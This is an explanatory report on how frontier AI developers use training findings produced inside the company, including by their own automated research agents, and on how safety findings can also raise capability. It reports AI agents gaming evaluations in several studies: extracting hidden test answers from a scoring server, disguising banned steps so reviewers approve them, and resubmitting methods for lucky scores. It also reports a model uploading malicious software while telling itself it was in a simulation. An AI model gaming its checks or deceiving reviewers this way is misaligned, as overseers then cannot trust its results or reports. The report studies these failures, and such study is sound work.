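# Internal use of training insights generated by a developer's own AI systems

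## Findings that stay inside the company

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies now use their own models to study how best to train the next ones. A training insight, or finding, is a result of that work that shows how a training choice changes a model's behaviour, ability or cost. It can be a long write-up or a change to three lines of code. The developer can use it in its next model without telling anyone outside, and nobody has to decide whether it may leave the company unless someone proposes to publish it.

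The same finding can serve both safety research, which aims to make models behave as intended or make their behaviour easier to check, and capability research, which aims to make models do more or do the same at lower cost. A developer that pays for safety research may also gain some capability. It remains unclear how directly findings contribute to capability work, and whether any internal rule could keep the two uses separate.

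### Making a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting what comes next. OpenAI described this process in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word from all the words before it, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Because web text contains examples of translation, summary and question answering, GPT-2 also gained some skill at each, though it remained well behind specialised systems. Frontier developers still pre-train in broadly this way, at a vastly larger scale.

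A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so the developer trains it to do so in post-training. This includes fine-tuning on chosen examples of good responses and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a reward signal scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Anthropic acknowledged in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that developers fine-tune models in many ways, "some of which probably have surprising unintended consequences".

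The training recipe is the full set of choices made for a training run, including data, architecture, optimiser settings, reward signals and the order of stages. A finding can be relevant to any of these choices.

Some findings concern efficiency. The "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which DeepMind published in 2022, showed that for a fixed computing budget, developers had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text. A developer that knew this could get a better model for the same money. Other findings concern data. For GPT-2, OpenAI kept only web pages linked in Reddit posts that had received at least three points from other users, and judged the resulting text better than that of comparable collections. Anyone who knows about this filter can copy it in an afternoon at little expense.

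Findings about reward signals change what the model learns to aim for. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges responses against a written list of principles, which reduces the need for human raters. Findings about behaviour link a training choice to how the model then behaves. For instance, training on human approval can teach a model to flatter its users, a fault known as sycophancy. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists sycophancy among the side-effects that companies' alignment research overlooks.

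### What a publication decision covers

Deciding whether, when and in what detail to release a research result outside the company takes work that a busy research team might otherwise skip. Someone has to write the result up so that outsiders can follow it, and someone has to take responsibility for it by name. The company then has to consider how competitors and people who might cause harm could use the result.

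OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is the classic example, although it concerned a finished model as much as the research behind it. In February 2019 the company released a technical paper and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would generate deceptive or abusive text at scale. In May it released a version with roughly three times as many parameters, saying it had weighed how easily various users could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would replicate the work, evidence of misuse, demand for beneficial uses, and the advice of outside experts. A 774-million-parameter version followed in August. By then, OpenAI reported, researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.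 OpenAI had also talked with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

Every consideration on OpenAI's list was about people outside OpenAI. The staged release did not limit what the company could do with its own know-how.

In a 2023 statement, Anthropic sorted its research into capabilities, alignment capabilities (new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless) and alignment science (checking whether those methods work). It said that it generally does not publish its capabilities research, which covers more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning algorithms, because it does not want to speed up progress across the field. It also said that it uses this research to produce and improve the models that it studies and uses in its alignment research. Anthropic presents both the withholding and the internal use as part of a safety strategy.

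Google DeepMind reportedly withheld research for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy around papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, says the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now", as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google researchers published the Transformer architecture in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. According to researchers' accounts repeated in Sherwood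 News's *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company also held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. All of these articles rely on the one Financial Times report and its mostly anonymous sources, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

Google has since reorganised DeepMind. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting directly to Google's chief executive, according to Nolan's (2026) *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy, but engineers she interviewed thought it was losing some of its independence from the parent company. She mentions no change to the publication rules. About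 a week earlier, the Financial Times had reported that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy and had reassigned, within a year, most of the researchers who originally wrote the AlphaFold protein-structure papers, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

Other signs point towards less disclosure, though none is a clean measurement. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found that developers disclose least about their most capable models and reveal little about how they train them (cited in Anews, *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful*, 2026). Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control even over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets (cited in Stan, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, 2026).

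Paper counts give a rough idea of how little AI companies publish. John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, examined all 317 private AI companies that had reached a value above a billion dollars between 1998 and 2025. According to a Chinese summary of his preprint, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), more than half had never led a scientific paper, and at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more qualifying papers. He did not count blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now put much of their research. Strauss and colleagues did include research posts from company websites, but after dividing credit among co-authors they still counted only 64 generative-AI papers for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic between January 2020 and March 2025. Outsiders don't know how many findings the companies made in that time, so they can't calculate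 what share was published.

Even a complete record of publication decisions would leave out how a developer uses its own results. In 2019, several of the people who later founded Anthropic worked out scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves as its size and training data grow. By Anthropic's account, the same team then led the effort to train GPT-3, partly because of those results, using about 250 times as much computation as GPT-2. The decision to build GPT-3 on the scaling laws was separate from the decision to publish them, and no publication rule covered it.

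Human researchers were already privately producing findings that shaped new models. *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post by Buck on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives further cases. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla laws before DeepMind published them. OpenAI was secretive for a while about reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. That project existed by November 2023, and OpenAI released the first resulting model, o1, in September 2024. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method.

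Stricter publication rules might even reduce scrutiny of internal use. Researchers who expect to be refused permission to publish have less reason to write up their results, which would leave reviewers without a write-up to read.

### When an AI system is the author

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use "internal deployment" to mean making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use such systems for AI research, since AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour these companies have, and they write that governance of the practice "appears absent". They also acknowledge a large gap in what outsiders know about it. There is little public evidence on how many findings AI systems produce inside companies or what records the companies keep, so the discussion of AI authorship below is mostly reasoning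 from how the work is set up.

Automated researchers differ from human ones most obviously in volume and speed. An automated researcher is an AI agent, or a group of them, that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and interprets the results. Suppose a developer runs 100 such agents and each finishes two experiments a day, producing 6,000 results a month. If a person needs half an hour to judge each result, the company needs about 19 full-time reviewers. These figures are invented, and a sensible company would filter out poor results before any person looked at them. But a process with several approvals per paper is designed for the pace of human authors, and even a modest fraction of that flow would overwhelm it.

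Many of these results would also never be written up. Human researchers write papers partly because papers bring them credit and help them get their next job. An AI agent has no career to advance, and unless the developer asks for a report, its result may survive only as a changed setting in the code or a short message to another agent. Anews, citing the news site Axios, reports that AI writes nearly 100% of Anthropic's code. That figure is third-hand and probably too high, but even if the share is much lower, many findings could exist only as code.

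Human authors can also object by refusing to continue, complaining to a manager or resigning in public. Nolan reports that more than 580 Google employees signed a letter in 2026 opposing a contract with the Pentagon, and that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over it after months of unsuccessful internal advocacy. That dispute concerned a customer rather than a training result, and it hardly suggests that staff objections carry much force. Still, human authors can object because they know about the finding and have a conscience and a reputation. When an AI writes the finding, the first person who can object is whoever reads it, and perhaps nobody does. A developer could instruct its agents to flag worrying results, but it would also decide what counts as worrying.

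Employees also take knowledge out of the company when they talk to friends or change employers. Buck hears things from friends at AI companies, mostly with their employers' permission and occasionally in what look to him like real leaks. Within one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. A result that is stored in an agent's files and that no employee has learned is less likely to get out this way.

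AI authorship can make oversight easier in one respect, because it can leave a better record than human research does. Much of human research happens in conversation and in people's heads, and failed experiments often leave no trace. An automated researcher works through text and code, so a developer can store every instruction, experiment, result and code change in searchable form. In principle, an auditor could trace a line in a finished training recipe back to the experiment that prompted it. This depends on the developer keeping the whole record and on someone examining it, and the agent's stated reasons for a change may not be its real ones.

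### What secrecy buys, and for how long

A serious argument for leaving findings unpublished is that private findings do not help rivals. People who worry that AI capabilities are advancing too fast have reason not to publish efficiency results, which would help every developer, including the careless ones. Anthropic gave this reason in 2023. The commercial argument is at least as strong. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, explains in 许's report that drug companies can publish and still hold a patent, whereas AI companies gain little from disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta adds that Google patented parts of the Transformer and nobody paid for it.

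Even so, I would not be relaxed about internal use, because the developer that made the finding still gets the full benefit. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out in the same report that both secret and freely published AI research could speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems. Secrecy also hides results that outsiders could use to improve safety.

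Buck writes that very little is public about how frontier companies do character training, the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality and values. One commenter on the post asks why companies guard it, given its modest commercial value, while another thinks it is already fairly open.

The advantage of keeping a finding secret depends on how long it stays secret. The only estimate in circulation is Buck's, about two and a half months. He compares a job at a frontier company, with all the private information that comes with it, to a crystal ball that shows everything he would otherwise know some months from now. He asks how many months ahead the ball would have to show to be as useful to him as the job in making AI go well.

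The figure is his median guess. It is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked, but he has not run a survey and says he would like someone to do one. It also applies to a well-connected researcher who hears a lot of gossip, so the gap is presumably wider for an ordinary outsider.

A larger problem with applying the estimate to training insights is that Buck is asking what would help a safety researcher. He ranks knowledge of how companies train for safety as the most valuable inside information, early knowledge of what new models can do as second, and advances in algorithms and architecture as historically the least important. A trick that halves the cost of a training run might be very valuable to a competitor but matter little by his measure.

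He argues separately that companies have little "secret sauce", because open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones. But he notes that developers of open models probably train them heavily on the outputs of closed models, which would make their own methods look better than they are. A commenter has the impression that companies have kept many trade secrets, and that people inside work on an idea for years before the company knows it will succeed. Neither side has data, and while two and a half months is a reasonable guess at how far an informed outsider lags on safety-relevant matters, it is a poor guide to any developer's lead in training know-how.

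Buck expects the gap to shrink in the near term, as competition pushes companies to release models soon after training them. He thinks it could widen sharply if one company pulls ahead because its AI systems are speeding up its research, since that company would face less pressure to release anything. By then, two and a half months of research would also produce far more findings than it does today.

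## How AI systems produce findings about training

People give an automated researcher a goal and a way to score progress towards it. Its AI agents then try one change to a training recipe after another, often hundreds within a few days. Most of what the agents write as they work goes to other agents.

### The loop, step by step

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes one such loop in detail. The researchers worked under Anthropic's fellowship programme and used agents based on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to train bad habits such as sycophancy out of small open models.

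People first pick the fault, collect benchmarks (standard tests with fixed scoring) that measure it, and write the rules. Four "librarian" agents then search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods. Five research agents read the survey and a briefing that names the benchmarks but includes none of the test questions. Each research agent ranks a few candidate methods, picks one, and writes a "mini-paper" that sets out the motivation, related work, training objective, data and settings. The agent must finish the mini-paper before it sees any results, and the system then locks the text so that the agent cannot change its reasons to suit the score.

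A Claude monitor reads the agent's code and checks it against the rules. Another monitor compares the code with the mini-paper and rejects the method if the paper leaves out something a reader would need to repeat the run. Approved code trains the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scores the result. The score and a copy of the code go onto a leaderboard and a forum, which all five agents read before their next attempt. The loop runs for up to 48 hours, or until the scores level off.

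| Step | What comes out | Who or what reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Briefing, benchmarks, rules | Research agents |
| Literature search | Survey of known methods | Research agents |
| Proposal | Mini-paper | A Claude monitor, and people if they choose |
| Coding | Training program | Two Claude monitors |
| Training | Trained model | Scoring program |
| Sharing | Score and copy of the code | The other research agents |
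| Whole run | Transcript of the agent's reasoning and actions | A Claude monitor, after the run |
| Selection | Winning recipe, and a claim that it works | Human researchers |

Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, each with its own mini-paper. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a person could not check nearly that many by rerunning them. They had another Claude model grade the mini-papers to assess how complex the methods were.

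The finding at the end of a run consists of a training recipe and a claim about its effects, for example that it reduces deception without affecting the model's other abilities. Checking the claim usually takes much longer than reusing the recipe.

Some loops don't produce anything like a paper. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier pipeline that starts from a single example of unsafe behaviour. One agent proposes hypotheses about which kinds of question trigger the behaviour and generates test questions for each, and another tries different mixes of training data and settings. The central document is an experiment log that records every hypothesis and training run to give the agents context for their next decision. A person could read the log, but the pipeline doesn't require anyone to. The pipeline worked reasonably well. On an outside test of sycophancy, it reduced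 the failure rate of a seven-billion-parameter model from 68% to 42%.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This figure is more reliable than the "nearly 100%" in press reports. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged, and Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck.

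### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a loop of this kind an open problem from safety research: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The score is the share of a performance gap that the student recovers:

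$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when it trains on correct answers. A student that scores 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap between a teacher score of 60% and a ceiling of 80%.

Both models were small: the teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of about 800 hours and cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

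One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, discards half the training examples. It keeps those where the teacher's label fits how the student already groups similar examples internally. This rule for choosing data, which fits in about twenty lines, is a typical training insight.

Wen and colleagues still shaped the search by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. More detailed guidance, whether a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas written in advance, made the agents perform worse. In development runs, the agents did best when the system copied every shared finding into each agent's own workspace, where the agent could browse results it would not have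 thought to search for.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the programs against tests and took their answers from the results. Some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one that scored best by chance, and built the next generation from it. Agents also extracted hidden test answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

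The human researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and kept using the tricks.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, says that the company detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up. Even so, the agents could submit as often as they liked against the same test set, so 0.97 probably overstates the winning method's performance. On data that the agents had not tuned on, which is a fairer test, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on maths and made coding worse.

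Wen and colleagues also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model and may not have tested the idea fairly, and one failed attempt is weak evidence about whether such findings can transfer. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, well short of the record. The researchers therefore seem never to have tested the best method at production scale, and its record score comes from a pair of models that no frontier developer would sell.

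### Fixing ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues designed their August study to make that kind of overfitting harder. It covered ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking, hallucination and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). The agents trained models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

For each fault, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the new method closed, as a percentage. The overall score was the geometric mean of these percentages, so an agent gained nothing by excelling at one test if it made no progress on another. For example, if a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. Using several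 benchmarks mattered because when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

The rules also prohibited methods from copying answers from the agent itself or any other frontier model, using benchmark data, generating training data with a larger model, or noticeably damaging general ability. The evaluator measured general ability with tests of college-level knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. It rejected a method if the trained model scored lower than the original on any test and their margins of error didn't overlap. A method could still pass if it caused a small loss on these tests, or any loss of an ability they don't measure.

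The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), with the other faults in between. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on an additional benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method for each fault to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. They also used Petri, an open-source tool that tests models in simulated adversarial conversations, and found that the trained models did better than the originals on almost every fault and conversation length.

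This is better evidence of transfer than the April study produced, though the largest models checked had only about 14 billion parameters. In a separate week-long experiment, teams of 12 agents worked directly on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten faults together.

The comparison with people needs more caution. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans submitted one idea and never saw a score, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that the maximum of that many noisy measurements is biased upwards.

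For deception, Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The agents' figure averages their best results over several runs, while the humans' figure averages all six of their ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents' lower cost is probably a more durable advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid the human researchers $150 an hour.

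Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea performed about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction. Both groups still drew on human expertise, because they had read the same published literature and relied on it heavily. The agents mostly found good versions of known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods were versions of one published technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers.

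Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could train a stronger one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment-relevant training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment work. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The agent thus produced a usable post-training dataset for a frontier model, but the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's alignment training, because the agent was optimising for the same audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

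Cheating was less common, or at least less visible, than in April. A monitor went through all 1,601 transcripts and flagged 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a banned step so that the reviewer would approve it. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The monitor was the same model as the agents it watched, and Anthropic's confidence in it rests on the agents' tendency to spell out their misbehaviour in their reasoning, which future models may not do.

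Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is common at frontier developers. Their method also requires a benchmark, so it cannot be used on faults that are too new or too rare for anyone to have written one.

### Faster code and better next steps

Both studies concern behaviour, but Anthropic also tests efficiency each time it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

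These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world training speed-ups. Production code that good engineers have already tuned has much less room for improvement. The comparison between models is still informative because the task stays the same. It shows a very large improvement in eleven months at work where timing the code is enough to tell whether a change helped.

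Anthropic separately tested how well Claude models choose what to try next. It used real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It favored Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

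Anthropic chose those moments because the human had done badly, so the 64% figure does not show that the model has better judgement than the researcher. In another 127 moments, where the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those rates, a model would come out ahead overall only if researchers took a wrong turn at more than about two-thirds of their decisions, which few do. A model with this record could still give a useful second opinion when someone notices that a project seems stuck.

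### When people still have to help

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own questions and run experiments with less supervision.

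Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This figure leaves out tasks that failed even with help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify successes and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

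The agents may still contribute substantially. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, and experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's computing capacity also grew over that period, so it is hard to say how much of the increase in experiments the agents caused.

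*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is a direct test of research without a fixed score. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

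They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, for reasons other than the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced finished documents. This surprised the team. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

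The agents failed at interpreting their results. Their first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up too quickly. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

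The two agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Over some fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose. To check whether their software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-detection project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a better, real-world dataset but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced no new contribution. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because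 Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the work with newer models, so these results may soon be out of date.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture, based on an automated reviewer's scores for papers by several AI systems. Of 39 papers by Anthropic's Claude Code, eight (21%) scored above the acceptance threshold for ICLR, another leading conference. The 39 papers averaged 5.45, between the averages for rejected human papers (5.34) and accepted ones (5.59). Those human averages are only a quarter of a point apart, so the score barely separates good papers from bad ones and is less informative here than expert judgement, even though the experts assessed only two papers.

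### Which findings agents produce reliably

Agents are dependable when a program can score the result, each attempt takes few resources, and the result must improve scores on several independent tests. Work that meets these conditions includes faster training code, rules for filtering data, mixes of training examples, and new versions of published methods that correct a measured fault. The evidence for findings of this type is good, even after allowing for the gamed scores and uneven human comparisons.

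AI agents are much weaker at producing findings that need interpretation, such as an explanation of why a method works or a claim that an approach cannot work. They are also poor at recognising when the evidence is too thin. They can produce many such claims in fluent prose, which makes the reader's job harder.

Findings from small models sometimes transfer to larger ones. The August results held on models several times larger, but the one production-scale trial in April failed. Transfer can also fail between models of similar size. Zhang and colleagues found that training settings that suited a Qwen model cut a Llama model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 46% to 12%. A developer would have to repeat the experiment on its own model before relying on settings developed on another.

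The more AI progress depends on original ideas, the more these weaknesses limit a developer. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much frontier development depends on the open-ended research they tested. Anthropic's argument is plausible, but the company has an interest in it, and nobody has published a breakdown of where recent gains came from.

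A developer can also benefit from findings that wouldn't make a publishable paper. In the rejected personas project, the agent found that fine-tuning a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly. Kirgis and colleagues describe the result as potentially interesting. Someone choosing training data could use such a result as soon as they had checked it.

The need for an automatic score also affects which subjects agents will be good at. Anthropic says alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capability research. Chen and colleagues expect serious alignment faults to show up increasingly in agent work that lasts for days, where each experiment is slow and expensive. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Both Anthropic studies gave the agents a safety problem,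 but the same loop would run at least as well on a capability benchmark, and a developer would need to change little more than the goal and the score.

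## Why a safety finding can also raise capability

Researchers who know why a training choice produces a behaviour usually know how to increase or reduce that behaviour. Suppose a developer discovers that its model pushes past obstacles because some training tasks reward only attempts that get around them. A safety team could edit those tasks to teach the model to stop when an obstacle is there for a good reason, and a product team could edit the same tasks to keep the model working through a long, frustrating coding job.

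Researchers have documented a capability gain for some kinds of finding and only argued for one in others.

### Training data and reward signals

In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and examined the model's training to find the cause.

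In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks where a flaw blocked the intended solution, and the model resorted to tactics such as guessing large numbers of passwords. The rate fell as training went on, which would be surprising if the tasks were rewarding the behaviour. Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause.

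A clearer result came from an experiment in which Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and trained it with more "alignment environments". Anthropic builds some of these by making an ordinary capability task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1.

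If a developer learns which training tasks teach a model to stop, it can leave those tasks out to get a model that keeps working. Anthropic faced a similar choice before releasing Mythos 5. It trained one version with early alignment environments and one without, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now says leaving the environments out was a mistake and doubts that they did much to cause the laziness. The released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the environments were not the only difference between the two.

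This case documents tracing behaviour to data for safety purposes. The capability use is an inference, based on the expectation that the same search should also find data that teaches a model to give up early or reason badly.

Repairing reward signals probably improves capability more directly. In 42% of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic's classifiers flagged for biased reasoning, the model decided that the tests would not check a rule, and in about 16% it guessed what the answer key contained. The safety reason to fix flawed tasks is that Anthropic has evidence that cheating learned in them can spread to serious misbehaviour elsewhere. Once the developer repairs the reward, the model also has to learn the task to score well, which it had little need to do when it could earn the reward by guessing the answer key.

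Deleting a broken task would remove the bad lesson without adding the useful practice that a repaired task could provide. Anthropic has repaired some environments and removed others. To show that the repairs raise capability, a developer would have to train one copy of a model on the broken tasks and another on the repaired ones, then compare their abilities. Until someone reports that comparison, the gain is plausible but unproven.

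### Feedback from people and models

The best-known example of safety work that also raised capability is training on human feedback. To make InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers, then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on people's rankings of the model's answers. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the much larger GPT-3. Alignment researchers had developed the method partly to get models to do what people intend, and it became a standard part of building commercial chatbots.

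*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives a reason to expect that some safety findings will also raise capability. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model on their preferences across tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code can amount to making it more generally intelligent. The paper suggests training on things people value regardless of the task, such as moral norms, because this should have less effect on general ability.

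How much of InstructGPT's gain counts as capability depends on how capability is defined, because the feedback may mostly have brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had. The distinction hardly matters to a developer selling a product, since the model became more useful to its users either way.

Feedback from AI systems, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also saves labour, and a developer could use the same set-up to judge how good an answer is as well as how harmless. The weak-to-strong problem that Anthropic gave its agents in April is tied more directly to capability, because it is scored by the student model's accuracy. A successful method produces a more accurate model without correct answers to train on, which a developer would want for reasons unrelated to safety.

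### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. Someone who can read a model's internal workings may be able to detect reasoning that leads towards deception, which is useful for safety. People who understand how a part of the model works can also try to build a better one, which could make the model more capable.

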